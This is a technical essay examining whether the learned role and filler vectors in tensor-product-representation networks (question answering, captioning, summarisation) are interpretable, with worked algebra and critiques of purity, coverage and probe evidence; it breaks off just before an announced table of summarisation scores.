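# Are the learned roles and fillers of explicit-binding neural networks interpretable?

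## Roles, fillers and what it would mean for them to be interpretable

Neural networks store information as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a person can seldom tell what a vector stands for by looking at it. Most interpretability research tries to work out what the vectors in an already trained network contain. A smaller tradition instead designs networks that compute two separate vectors for each item they handle, such as a word, a digit or a node in a tree. The *filler* represents the item's content, and the *role* represents its position or function in a larger structure. The network then combines the two into one object, a step called *binding*.

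These explicit-binding networks descend from a proposal that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. Researchers built most of the examples discussed here between 2017 and 2021, for question answering, mathematics and summarisation, and reported that the trained roles were interpretable. For instance, one role took in determiners (words like "the" and "an"), and another took in digits in the denominator of a fraction. "Interpretable" can mean several things, and evidence that a role is interpretable in one sense may not show that it is interpretable in the others.

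### The binding problem

Suppose a network encodes a sentence by adding up one vector per word, with cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1). Leaving the verb aside, "cats chase dogs" comes to (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3). "Dogs chase cats" also comes to (4, 3), because order doesn't affect a sum, so the encoding doesn't show who chases whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of sentences and points to the same problem with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call the question of how a brain or an artificial network ties a piece of content to its place the binding problem.

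A crude solution is to give every combination its own vector, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated. This distinguishes the sentences, but 10,000 words in 50 positions would need half a million vectors, and nothing the network learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. Partly for this reason, McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that large language models work this way.

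### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, starts by breaking a structure into filler-role pairs. The string *aba*, for example, becomes *a* in first position, *b* in second, *a* in third. Each filler and each role gets a vector. Binding multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which yields a matrix (the outer product, written ⊗), and the matrices for all the pairs are then added up:

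T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

This sum is a tensor product representation, or TPR. Suppose the role vectors for the same two nouns are subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Cats as subject is then the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and dogs as object is the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). "Cats chase dogs" is their sum, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), whereas "dogs chase cats" has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The two sentences now have different representations, and a reader can identify the words because the left column is the subject and the right column is the object.

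That legibility comes from the very simple role vectors, each of which keeps a column to itself. Smolensky wanted the general case, in which a role is a pattern spread over all the available numbers. With subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, 2), "cats chase dogs" has rows (4, 7) and (3, 4), and neither column is a word any more. The words are still there. *Unbinding* recovers them by multiplying the matrix by a vector made for the purpose. For the subject this vector is (2, −1), because its inner product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0:

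(4 × 2 − 7 × 1, 3 × 2 − 4 × 1) = (1, 2) = cats

The unbinding vector for the object is (−1, 1), and it returns (3, 1), the vector for dogs. In general, the unbinding vector uⱼ must satisfy rᵢ · uⱼ = 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so that only the wanted filler remains in the sum. Smolensky proved that such vectors exist, and that unbinding is therefore exact, whenever the role vectors in the structure are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

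Without that condition, the guarantee no longer holds. If the object role were (2, 2), twice the subject role, the matrix would hold only the blend cats + 2 × dogs, and no operation on it could recover how much each word contributed. A simpler procedure unbinds with the role vector itself instead of a vector computed for the purpose, but it keeps the fillers separate only when the roles are at right angles to each other. In the original example, it gives (11, 7) for the subject, which is two parts cats to three parts dogs, so the wrong word outweighs the right one. Smolensky calls this leakage "intrusion". McCoy and colleagues add that unbinding can still be accurate in practice when the roles are not strictly independent, though its accuracy then has to be measured.

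Large networks often replace the outer product too, because the matrix grows with the length of both vectors. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) multiplies filler and role number by number, which keeps only the diagonal of the full matrix. For "cats chase dogs" with the spread-out roles, the diagonal is (4, 4), and those two numbers cannot determine the four numbers in the two fillers. The real network has several attention heads (parallel units that gather information from other positions) and sends the binding from each through a separate matrix before adding them. This may keep the bindings distinguishable, but Smolensky's theorem no longer guarantees it.

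The formula doesn't specify which roles to use. Smolensky compares roles for absolute position with roles defined by neighbours, such as "comes after *a* and before *b*". Neighbour roles suit the English past tense, where the ending depends on the sound before it, but they give *aaa* and *aaaa* the same set of pairs. Position roles distinguish those strings, but superimposing *ab* and *cd* with them gives the same sum as superimposing *ad* and *cb*. A hypothesis about which roles a representation uses is called a *role scheme*, and applying the algebra requires choosing one first.

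### Where the roles come from

In some networks the designer decides what each role means. For example, a designer can encode the number 985 by binding 5, 8 and 9 to role vectors for ones, tens and hundreds. The Differentiable Tree Machine, which Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, has designer-defined roles for the nodes of binary trees. Each possible node receives a role vector before training starts, so a tree three levels deep below the root has 15. These vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so each also serves as its own unbinding vector. The designers also write the matrices that extract or join subtrees, and training only determines which of these operations to apply to which tree. Because the designers assigned each role to a node, such as the one reached by going left, then right,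 then right again, no experiment is needed to learn what a role refers to.

Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), who use the 985 example in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, consider it infeasible to design by hand all the roles that sentences would need, from tense to the relation between a verb and its arguments. Their network learns its roles instead, as do the other networks whose roles people have tried to name.

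Learned roles come in two forms. In the first, the network holds a *role dictionary*, a fixed-size set of role vectors that training adjusts. *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes the first network that its builders examined for grammatical roles in this way. The network has a dictionary of 20 roles and uses 100 "symbols" as fillers. For each word it computes 20 weights, and the word's role vector is the weighted sum of the dictionary entries, so a word can draw on several roles at once. A penalty during training favours weights in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, but nothing enforces this after training. Jiang and colleagues use 50 roles in every layer and observe that most of the weights end up close to 0 or 1.

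Although the dictionary has only 50 entries, a word can have any of a far larger number of roles. Each of the eight attention heads in the summarisation network makes its own selection, and the word's full role vector concatenates the eight results. Even if each head picked exactly one entry, a single layer would allow 50⁸ combinations, about 39 trillion. A label for one dictionary entry therefore describes only an eighth of the word's role in that layer.

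Schlag and colleagues' network has no dictionary of roles. It uses *continuous roles*, which means that every head computes a new role vector at every position from the network's current state there, and the vector can land anywhere in its space. Researchers have to group these vectors before they can ask what "a role" means in such a network. Schlag and colleagues took the role vectors that one randomly chosen head produced on 128 arithmetic problems and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort them into 20 clusters, a number they chose themselves.

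Whichever form the learned roles take, the architecture guarantees only that there is a vector in the place its designers call "role" and that the network multiplies it with another vector. Palangi and colleagues first call these places "slots", say that they have no meaning before training, and switch to "roles" only after stating their hypothesis that the slots will turn out to be grammatical. The numbers of the dictionary entries carry no meaning either, since swapping entries 9 and 17, along with the weights that select them, would leave the network's answers unchanged. The training penalty in their system favors selecting a single entry, regardless of grammar. A network could satisfy it by sorting words by length or frequency, or by using the role to store extra content. Schlag and colleagues likewise write that their roles need interpretation after the fact. Every name for a learned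 role is in this sense a *post hoc label*, and its value depends on what the person who assigned it then checked.

### Five claims

"The roles are interpretable" can stand for at least five claims.

The most common sense of "interpretable" is *match*: the items that the network assigns to a role share a category. One can test this by choosing a threshold, listing the items whose weight on the role exceeds it, and counting how many belong to the category. With continuous roles, cluster membership replaces the threshold. The count can be taken as a share of the role's items or of the category's items, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, nearly all the words in a role may be verbs while nearly all the verbs in the text are assigned to other roles. Calling it "the verb role" would then describe its members fairly but give a poor account of how the network treats verbs.

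*Decodability* means that the category can be predicted from the role vector. The test is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the role vectors of labelled items and score it on items it was not trained on. A probe uses all the numbers in the vector at once, so it can succeed even where no single role corresponds to the category. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that a probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, and that later layers may never use what the probe detects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a good score establishes only that some function of the vector predicts the category, and many different functions can score equally well. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses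 a stricter test. It alters the inputs so that the property in question changes, then tests whether the same probe still predicts it correctly without retraining.

*Separation* means that the role does not carry the filler's information and the filler does not carry the role's. *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages* (2022) describes the role vector as a structural encoding intended to be independent of content, and Jiang and colleagues say that their network disentangles syntax from meaning. Separation can be tested by probing the role vectors for content and the filler vectors for structure, and checking whether the probes do worse there than on the vector where the information belongs. Finding syntax in the roles is not enough, because the fillers may hold the same syntax. The designs neither guarantee separation nor rule it out.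 Palangi and colleagues compute a word's symbol and its role from the same inputs, and the summarisation network computes the role weights directly from the filler. In natural language the separation can never be total, because a role that singles out determiners, for example, narrows the word down to a few dozen candidates. The opposite of separation is *entanglement*, which comes in degrees.

Another claim concerns *causal effect*, meaning that editing the role changes the network's behaviour in the way the label predicts. To test this, researchers replace an item's role, leave its filler alone, and compare the new output with the predicted one. McCoy and colleagues give a clear example, although in an ordinary language model whose role structure they had to infer. The input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They edited the model's internal vector to move "clever" from the role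 of subject adjective to that of object adjective, and the model continued as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The output has to change in the predicted way, because scrambling a role vector will usually damage the output somehow, which shows that the network uses the vector but is little evidence for the label.

How well a probe can decode information from a vector does not establish whether that vector affects the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image-processing transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the vectors at the objects' positions, even though overwriting those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little from the same positions, but overwriting the vectors there flipped the answer. Those networks have no built-in roles,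 but the same could happen with explicit role vectors.

*Uniqueness*, finally, is the claim that no other set of roles describes the network equally well. Researchers can test it by fitting rival role schemes to the same network and comparing them, for instance by *substitution accuracy*, which is how often the output is still right when a TPR built on the scheme replaces the network's own encoding. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports rival explanations that fitted equally well in every kind of analysis it covers, though only for networks without explicit roles.

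### A role that passes one test and fails another

A role can match its label well and still not do what the label suggests. For example, a hypothetical network reads sentences like "cats chase dogs" and answers the question "Who is chasing?" It has a dictionary of two roles for nouns, A and B. After training, an analyst collects 1,000 nouns that the network assigned to role A and finds that 970 are subjects. The analyst labels role A "subject", which is a good label by the standard of match.

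Inside this network, though, each filler has three numbers. The first two identify the word and the third records its place in the sentence, so cats is (1, 2, 1) and dogs is (3, 1, 3). The last layer unbinds both roles, compares the third numbers of the two fillers, and returns the word with the smaller one. For "cats chase dogs", it correctly answers "cats".

Suppose we now swap the roles, binding cats to B and dogs to A, and change nothing else. If role A functions as "subject" in the rest of the network, the network should answer "dogs", as it would for "dogs chase cats". It still answers "cats", because 1 is still smaller than 3, so the claim of causal effect fails.

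The two roles in this network keep the fillers separable in the sum, as any two linearly independent vectors would. Training only required a sentence's two nouns to have different roles, and assigning the first noun to role A was an easy way to do that. Every training sentence happened to put its subject first, so a list of role A's members looks like a list of subjects. A probe trained on the role vectors would also identify subjects with about 97% accuracy. Probing the fillers for role information would have given some warning, since it would have shown that their third number encodes each noun's place in the sentence, when it should encode only content.

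## Naming roles by the words assigned to them

The most direct way to find out what a learned role stands for is to list the words the trained network assigned to it and look for what they have in common. Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues did this with the Tensor Product Recurrent Network, the question-answering network introduced above. They first described the work in *Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering* (2017) and presented a revised version at a conference in 2018. The interpretation of the roles is the same in both versions, but the reported loss of accuracy from the design differs.

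### How the network selects a role

Palangi and colleagues started from BiDAF, an existing system that answers questions about a passage of text. Two of its six layers use LSTMs, recurrent networks that read words in order and carry a state from each word to the next. The researchers replaced only the LSTM in the earlier of these two layers, which encodes the words of the question and the passage. The new layer uses the vector for the current word and its own output for the previous word to compute a weight for each of the 100 symbols, which serve as fillers, and each of the 20 roles. A sigmoid function keeps each weight between 0 and 1, but the weights don't have to add up to 1.

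The weighted sums are a symbol vector and a role vector of ten numbers each. Their outer product is a 10 × 10 matrix, which passes to the next word and to the deeper layers. The new layer never adds the matrices of different words together, so no later step has to unbind one word from a sentence. Smolensky's guarantee of exact unbinding would not cover a sum that used all 20 role vectors, because 20 vectors of ten numbers each cannot be linearly independent.

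For a list of weights a₁, a₂, … the training penalty that favours one symbol and one role per word is

Q(a) = Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

and it applies once to the symbol weights and once to the role weights. The term on the left is zero only if every weight is exactly 0 or 1. It puts no limit on how many weights are 1, so a word could satisfy it by selecting all 20 roles, or none. The term on the right excludes both cases, since it is zero only if the squared weights sum to 1. Both terms vanish together only when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, a pattern known as *one-hot*.

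This formula only lightly penalizes some blends of two roles. A word that gives two roles a weight of 1 each gets a penalty of 1, as does a word that gives every role a weight of 0. But a word that gives two roles a weight of 0.71 each gets a penalty of only about 0.09, because its squared weights sum to about 1. Palangi and colleagues also multiply the penalty by 0.00001 before adding it to the error on the questions. They report that the trained weights are approximately one-hot, but their interpretations for plurals and subjects depend on weights well away from both 0 and 1.

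The network was trained on SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of the article, and the network marks where it starts and ends. The data doesn't label subjects, verbs or other grammatical categories, so whatever grammar the roles reflect must come from learning to answer questions.

To interpret the roles, the researchers examined the words of the questions, using only the half of the new layer that reads from left to right. They rescaled each word's 20 role weights so that the squares sum to 1, then assigned the word to a role if its rescaled weight exceeded a threshold set separately for that role. After rescaling, a word that uses one role has a weight of 1 on it, and a word spread evenly across four roles has a weight of 0.5 on each. The threshold therefore limits how many roles a word can be assigned to, from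 at most two at 0.65 to as many as 15 at 0.25.

### Six labelled roles

Palangi and colleagues labelled six of the 20 roles. Role 9 is the determiner role, and 96% of the words that exceed a threshold of 0.65 on it are determiners. It covers 76% of the occurrences of "the", 52% of "an", 46% of "a" and 36% of "its", as well as a few occurrences of "of" and "Century".

Verbs and adjectives make up 82% of the words assigned to role 17. The researchers call this role a semantic category, the predicate, because the verb in "the girl runs" and the adjective in "the tall girl" both describe the girl, despite the different word order.

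Role 10 tracks plurals. Its weight is above 0.25 for every occurrence of "areas" and below 0.25 for every occurrence of "area". Pronouns show the same pattern, with average weights of 0.1 for "he" and "him", 0.4 for "they" and 0.6 for "them". The network marks the distinction with intermediate weights, so it is not exactly selecting role 10 for plurals and leaving it unused for singulars.

Role 6 is labeled as marking subjects as opposed to objects. The researchers tested this label on pronouns because they are the only English words with different subject and object forms. Role 6 has a high weight for 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only one of 27 occurrences of "him" and none of 34 of "them". A high weight is one above 0.52 for "he" and "him" but above 0.18 for "they" and "them", so a weight of 0.4 counts as an object for the first pair and as a subject for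 the second.

The choice of pronouns also limits the evidence for role 6. Because "he" and "him" are different words, a network could give them different roles without representing who does what in the sentence, just as it could with "cat" and "tree". Palangi and colleagues don't report a harder test of whether the weight on role 6 changes for a noun like "king" between "the king defeated" and "defeated the king", where the word itself stays the same.

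Role 1 covers the opening of a question, roughly from the question word to the first content word after it, as in "how many teams" or "what honorary title". One interpretation is that it approximates the phrase that restricts what a valid answer can be. Role 7 distinguishes two uses of the name "Doctor Who".

### Purity and coverage

An analyst can measure how well a role matches a category by the share of the role's words that belong to the category (*purity*) or the share of the category's words that are assigned to the role (*coverage*). The available figures for the six roles are below. Those for roles 6 and 7 come from adding up the reported counts.

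| Role | Label | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 96% | 70% of "a", "an" and "the" |
| 17 | Predicate | 82% | 4% of verbs |
| 10 | Plural | Not reported | All of "areas", none of "area" |
| 6 | Subject | Not reported beyond pronouns | 188 of 201 "he" and "they" |
| 1 | Question phrase | Not reported | All 30 question-word uses of "who" in questions naming Doctor Who |
| 7 | Common-noun use of "Doctor Who" | 13 of 15 | 13 of 18 |

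Role 17 shows how much purity and coverage can differ. Suppose the questions contain 10,000 verbs. At 4% coverage, the network assigns 400 of them to role 17. If, for simplicity, role 17 held no adjectives, a purity of 82% would mean that it held about 488 words, 88 of which were not verbs. The label "verb role" would suit those 488 words, but no other labelled role accounts for the remaining 9,600 verbs.

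A word in role 17 is therefore probably a verb or an adjective, but a word's absence from role 17 tells an analyst almost nothing about it. Palangi and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion from such an absence. In five questions, the word "Doctor" follows "to", as in "to Doctor Who". The Stanford tagger, a standard program for labeling parts of speech, mislabels "Doctor" as a verb in four of them. The network gives "Doctor" almost no weight on role 17 in all five, and the researchers count this as avoiding the tagger's mistake. But 96% of verbs don't select role 17 either. If the network had treated "Doctor" exactly like an ordinary verb, and the five cases were independent, the chance that none of them would select role 17 is 0.96⁵, or about 82%.

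The symbols can fail in the opposite way. Palangi and colleagues interpreted them by matching each of 120,950 words to its closest symbol and examining the words closest to each symbol. They call symbol 29 the "month of the year" symbol because the model selects it at least some of the time for ten of the twelve months. The model always selects it for March and June, selects it in 29% of cases for January, and never selects it for May or September. Yet of the 30 different words closest to symbol 29, only "March" and "Feb" are months. Seventeen are years, such as 1862 and 1846, and others include "kilometre", "mile" and "slavery". The label "dates" or "quantities" would describe this list at least as well.

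Purity also has to be compared with chance. If words were assigned to a role at random, its purity would equal the category's share of all words, so 82% is impressive for a category that makes up a tenth of the text and less so for one that makes up half. The researchers do not report how common predicates are in the questions.

### The Doctor Who comparison

SQuAD has many questions about the television programme *Doctor Who*, which let the researchers compare role 7 with an outside standard. The phrase is a proper noun with one referent in "Doctor Who travels", but it works as a common noun in "the first Doctor Who", since there have been several. The questions contain 167 proper-noun uses and 18 common-noun uses. The Stanford tagger gets 37 of the 167 and 9 of the 18 wrong, for 46 errors. If a high weight on role 7 means "common noun" and a low one "proper noun", the network gets 2 of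 the 167 and 5 of the 18 wrong, for 7 errors.

The tagger is a weak baseline on this phrase. A rule that called every instance a proper noun would make only 18 errors, less than half as many as the tagger. Role 7 still beats the rule, identifying 13 of the 18 common-noun uses while mislabeling 2 proper nouns, which is good evidence that something in role 7 tracks the distinction. Its accuracy on new questions is less clear, because the researchers don't describe fixing the label and threshold on one set of questions and counting errors on another. They also report that for the form "the *n*th Doctor Who", the network is right in 17 of 19 cases and the tagger in 8. Those 19 cases cannot all be among the 18 common-noun uses, so at least one of the totals is wrong.

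Role 1 does well on the word "Who" in the same questions. The tagger labels "Who" a question word in all 167 uses where it is only part of a name. The network does not assign role 1 in 81% of these uses, and the rest fall inside a longer question phrase that begins with a genuine question word. It also assigns role 1 to all 30 genuine question words in these questions. Because role 1 covers all the genuine cases, its absence is informative, unlike the absence of role 17.

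### From a wrong symbol to a wrong answer

Several symbols have plausible meanings. The words closest to symbol 27 are mostly occupations, such as "composer" and "engineer", and those closest to symbol 6 are mostly places and political units, though they also include "flexibility" and "donors". The researchers could not identify a meaning for others, such as symbol 2, whose closest words include "phrase", "wrong", "God" and "nickname".

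The researchers can test their labels on the different uses of "who", which all share one spelling. The model assigns symbol 52 to all 1,062 occurrences of "who" as the main question word. Of the 169 uses in a name, 126 get symbol 98, 27 get symbol 52 and 16 get symbol 97, whose meaning is unclear. The researchers interpret symbol 25 as the relative pronoun, as in "the actor who", but only 14 of the 45 relative pronouns get it, while 26 get symbol 98, the supposed symbol for names. Like role 17, symbol 25 is pure but has low coverage.

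Unlike the role labels, these labels make it possible to link a misreading inside the network to a wrong answer. One question asks what type of television show *Doctor Who* is. The network gives "Who" symbol 52, as if the word were asking about a person, and answers "Time Lord", the character's species, which would suit a question beginning with "who". Palangi and colleagues count nine wrong answers that came with a wrong symbol of this sort, and four of them (44%) are answers of this kind. Among wrong answers that came with the correct symbol, 98, the share is 9%. The passage reporting this gives the symbol as 25, although the error it describes involves symbol 52.

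Nine is a very small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for four out of nine runs from about 14% to 79%, and the researchers don't give the counts behind the 9%. The comparison also shows only a correlation, since an unusually worded question could cause both the wrong symbol and the wrong answer. Swapping symbol 52 for symbol 98 in the same question and checking whether "Time Lord" goes away would test whether the symbol causes the error. Later researchers made such swaps in other networks. Palangi and colleagues say their error analysis is in its infancy, but it is the only part of the study that connects a label to what the network does.

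### Would an ordinary network's clusters look as good?

If role 9 does collect determiners, the reason could be that the architecture separates roles from fillers, or that any network that reads English well enough to answer questions will treat determiners alike. To tell these apart, one could take the vectors from the LSTM that the new layer replaced in the original BiDAF, sort them into 20 clusters, pick the six that are easiest to name, and measure purity and coverage in the same way. Palangi and colleagues compare the two systems only on accuracy.

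Palangi and colleagues' reasoning predicts that the LSTM would do well. They argue that the roles should resemble linguists' categories because good networks converge on similar early representations of language, much as vision networks do. If so, the LSTM has found the same regularities. McCoy and colleagues give a further reason to expect this in their 2026 paper, which tests whether ordinary networks implicitly build TPRs when they perform symbolic tasks. The explicit design would then make the roles more convenient to study. Palangi and colleagues point out that a single unit in their network indicates how strongly a word selects a given role, so the analyst doesn't have to search for the category first. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than making an unreadable network readable.

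The match may also be looser than it looks, because they chose which roles to report after inspecting them and drew the six labels from very different kinds of category: a part of speech, a semantic class, a grammatical number, a phrase type, a grammatical function and the distinction between proper and common nouns. If role 17 had held only nouns, or only the words that follow "which", it would have counted as a success under a different label. With 50 such categories and 20 roles there are 1,000 pairs to search, and the best few will look good even if the network sorts words by something else, such as frequency. Adjustable thresholds make good matches even easier to find. The 96% purity of role 9 is unlikely to be a coincidence, but determiners are also a small set of very frequent words that come before nouns, so the network could have grouped them by frequency or position.

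In their defence, Palangi and colleagues predicted approximate matches. Before the analysis, they hypothesised that the words selecting a given role would form a grammatically related class, and they describe the roles as approximations of grammatical categories. This hypothesis is about purity and doesn't require each category to have one role, so 4% coverage for role 17 is compatible with it. Palangi and colleagues also see no reason to treat a conventional part-of-speech scheme as the right answer, and the Doctor Who results give some support for this view.

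"Approximately" has no lower limit here, because the study did not specify in advance what purity would count against the hypothesis or how many of the 20 roles had to pass. The hypothesis concerned roles in general, but six labelled roles and 14 unlabelled ones are consistent with a network in which some roles are grammatical and most are not. A fairer reading is that the study shows grammatical information reaching the role weights without anyone supplying it, but leaves open how much of the role system the labels explain.

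### The accuracy cost belongs to a different network

The abstract of the 2018 version states that interpretability need not reduce performance, as does a workshop abstract by Palangi, Huang and colleagues (2017), *Grammatically-Interpretable Learned Representations in Deep NLP Models*. The evidence is that the network's answer exactly matched a human answer on 66.6% of test questions, against 67.1% for BiDAF. However, that network has 600 symbols and 100 roles, while the one whose roles Palangi and colleagues labelled has 100 symbols and 20 roles.

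In the 2017 version, a network of that smaller size matched exactly on 65.3% of questions, against 68.0% for BiDAF, and the abstract acknowledges a loss of a few percentage points. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the researchers kept settings that BiDAF's builders had optimised for the LSTM. The roles have therefore been named only in the network that lost nearly three points, and not in the larger one, which lost almost nothing. The larger network's roles might be just as readable, or it might spread determiners over ten of its 100 roles, so that each was pure but none could be called the "determiner role".

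### Reading roles from the vectors that retrieve words

*Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes a related network from the same group, trained to write captions for photographs. A vision network first turns the image into 2,048 numbers, and two connected LSTMs then write the caption word by word. One LSTM maintains a matrix S, which could hold a TPR of the words still to come, and the other produces an unbinding vector u for each word. Multiplying S by u gives a filler, f = Su, and the network outputs the word whose vector fits f best.

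This design uses only the unbinding half of the algebra and never computes a role vector. If S is a TPR, each unbinding vector u retrieves the filler of one role, and an analyst can name that role from the words that similar unbinding vectors retrieve. Huang and colleagues call the network "TPR-capable". They acknowledge that nothing forces S to be a TPR, and they do not prove that it is one.

They began with 1,000 words from captions for test images, which a parser had sorted into 17 parts of speech. They report that the space of unbinding vectors divides into 17 regions in which, on average, 76.3% of the words share a part of speech. This is well above the 36% or so expected from regions drawn at random, since 360 of the 1,000 words are nouns. But they don't explain how they drew the regions. In a space of 625 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 1,000 points into nearly any two groups,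 provided the points have no special arrangement. These vectors do have one, since the network computes each from a state of only 25 numbers, which limits the possible divisions by an unknown amount. Regions drawn using the part-of-speech labels could still look much purer than regions drawn without them.

Their next analysis avoids this problem. They ran the network on the 113,287 training images, collected about 1.2 million unbinding vectors, and sorted them into two clusters with a standard algorithm that had no access to parts of speech. Then they assigned the vectors from 5,000 test captions to the nearer cluster. One cluster produced nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives, and the other produced verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. Except for the first word of a caption, which could come from either cluster, nearly all words followed this split, including 96.9% of 16,683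 nouns, 95.8% of 3,558 verbs and 88.0% of 2,543 adjectives. Only 8 of the 13 adverbs did.

These figures measure coverage, which is easier to achieve with two clusters than with 20. The verb-like cluster holds about 31% of all the words, so chance alone would put about 31% of the verbs in it, and 96% is still a strong result. The cluster's purity depends on the label. The reported counts add up to 91% verbs, prepositions, conjunctions or adverbs, but only 28% of the cluster's words are verbs, and 64% are prepositions or conjunctions. Huang and colleagues call the cluster verb-like because verbs, prepositions and conjunctions can all precede a noun phrase. This is a reasonable linguistic observation, but they made it after seeing which words were grouped together.

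They used ten clusters and inspected the first 100 captions by hand. One cluster produces the first word of every caption and nothing else, and another does the same for the second word. These are the cleanest matches in any of the three studies, and they match position rather than grammar. The clusters for later words match parts of speech, but less exactly. One is 88% nouns, one is 90% determiners and one is 91% prepositions, most of them spatial. Others are mixtures, including one with 54% nouns and 43% determiners. No cluster consists mainly of verbs. The nearest has 37% verbs, 36% prepositions and 20% full stops.

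A caption network could produce such clusters without representing grammatical roles. The unbinding vector has to help select the next word, and most words in these captions belong to only one part of speech. If the network used similar vectors each time it produced a given common word, the clusters would line up with parts of speech. This could happen with the indefinite article, which accounts for 7,248 of the 39,488 words in the two-cluster analysis and has only two forms, "a" and "an". Comparing the vectors for noun and verb uses of a word such as "surf" would help distinguish the two explanations.

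Here too, the ordinary LSTM is a baseline only for performance. The new network scores slightly higher on every caption measure. On BLEU-4, for example, which counts matching four-word sequences, it scores 0.305 against 0.292. Huang and colleagues write that their network, unlike standard LSTMs, "admits a level of interpretability", but the LSTM also selects each word from an internal state, and they did not cluster those states.

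### Predicting parts of speech from unbinding vectors

If unbinding vectors contain grammatical information, a program should be able to use them to label words. Huang, Deng and colleagues tested this with a related network in *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (2018). The network computes each unbinding vector as a weighted sum of fixed vectors at right angles to each other. These fixed vectors resemble a role dictionary whose entries the designers chose in advance but did not label. The researchers trained the network to read a sentence and reproduce it, which requires no grammatical labels, and saved the unbinding vector for each word. They then trained a second network, a bidirectional LSTM, to predict parts of speech from these vectors.

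On a standard test section of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-assigned labels, this tagger labeled 97.4% of words correctly, compared with 97.3% for the Stanford tagger. On another section, the figures were 97.3% and 97.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the unbinding vectors capture grammatical information.

Their equations show, however, that the tagger also combines the LSTM's output with matrices that depend on the word being labelled, and for many English words, the word alone is enough to guess the part of speech. The LSTM can also learn grammatical patterns from the labelled training data. Training the same tagger without the unbinding vectors, or with random vectors in their place, would measure what they add. The study includes no such run, so matching a good tagger shows only that the vectors did no harm.

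The experiment on parsing, or recovering the tree of phrases in a sentence, has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues write that their parser works from unbinding vectors while others take words as input, but theirs also uses part-of-speech labels from the tagger, which reads the words. It scored 0.908 on an F1 measure of correct phrases, below the 0.921 of an earlier neural parser. Its score rose to 0.965 when they gave it the correct division of each sentence into phrases, so that it only had to name them. They present this as beating the earlier parser by 4.4 points, although that parser had to find the phrases itself.

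The tagging result would be stronger evidence if a simpler classifier had achieved it from the role vectors alone, because such a classifier could have learned little of the grammar on its own. Later tests on Transformers with role dictionaries were closer to this.

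## Reading grammar out of role vectors with probes

Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test than the tagging experiment. Their summarisation network is a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its encoder reads an article, and its decoder writes the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The team trained one set of probes on the network's role vectors and another on its fillers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of the word the decoder was about to write.

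### Computing the role from the filler

The encoder and the decoder have six layers each, and every layer handles one vector of 512 numbers per token. A layer first applies attention and adds the result to the vector it received. In a plain Transformer this sum, F, goes straight to the next step. In the summarisation network F is the filler, and the layer computes a role from it:

R = softmax(F W) r

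Here r is the layer's role dictionary, and W is a matrix of learned weights that turns the filler into 50 scores, one per dictionary entry. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the role is the weighted average of the 50 entries. Each of the eight heads has its own W and contributes 64 numbers to the full role vector, which is as long as the filler.

The layer then binds the two and adds the filler back in:

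output = R ⊙ F + F

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. If the filler starts with 4 and −2 and the role with 0.6 and 0.8, the output starts with 4 × 0.6 + 4 = 6.4 and −2 × 0.8 − 2 = −3.6. The role therefore multiplies each number in the filler by one plus the matching number in the role.

In the trained network the rescaling is usually milder. Every dictionary entry has length one, so the squares of its 64 numbers add up to 1 and a typical number is about 0.125 in size. A typical role therefore raises or lowers each number in the filler by about an eighth, although a role could concentrate its length in a few places and change those more. The output is mostly filler, which may help explain similar probe scores on the output and the filler.

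This network mostly chooses a single role, even though it has no training penalty that favours doing so, unlike the question-answering network. In more than 90% of selections, one dictionary entry takes over 98% of the weight. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these nearly discrete choices are linked to the syntax they find in the roles, arguing that structure suits a small discrete space and meaning suits a larger continuous one. But eight such choices allow 39 trillion combinations, far more than the number of words in English, so the network could give every word its own combination and still look discrete. Jiang and colleagues also chose the dictionary size for validation performance, not readability, after trying sizes from 20 to 1,000.

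### Did the roles improve the summaries?

ROUGE scores measure how much a summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Jiang and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on each of four datasets. One was a plain Transformer, one used the continuous roles of Schlag and colleagues, and one used the role dictionary. The test scores below are ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-2.

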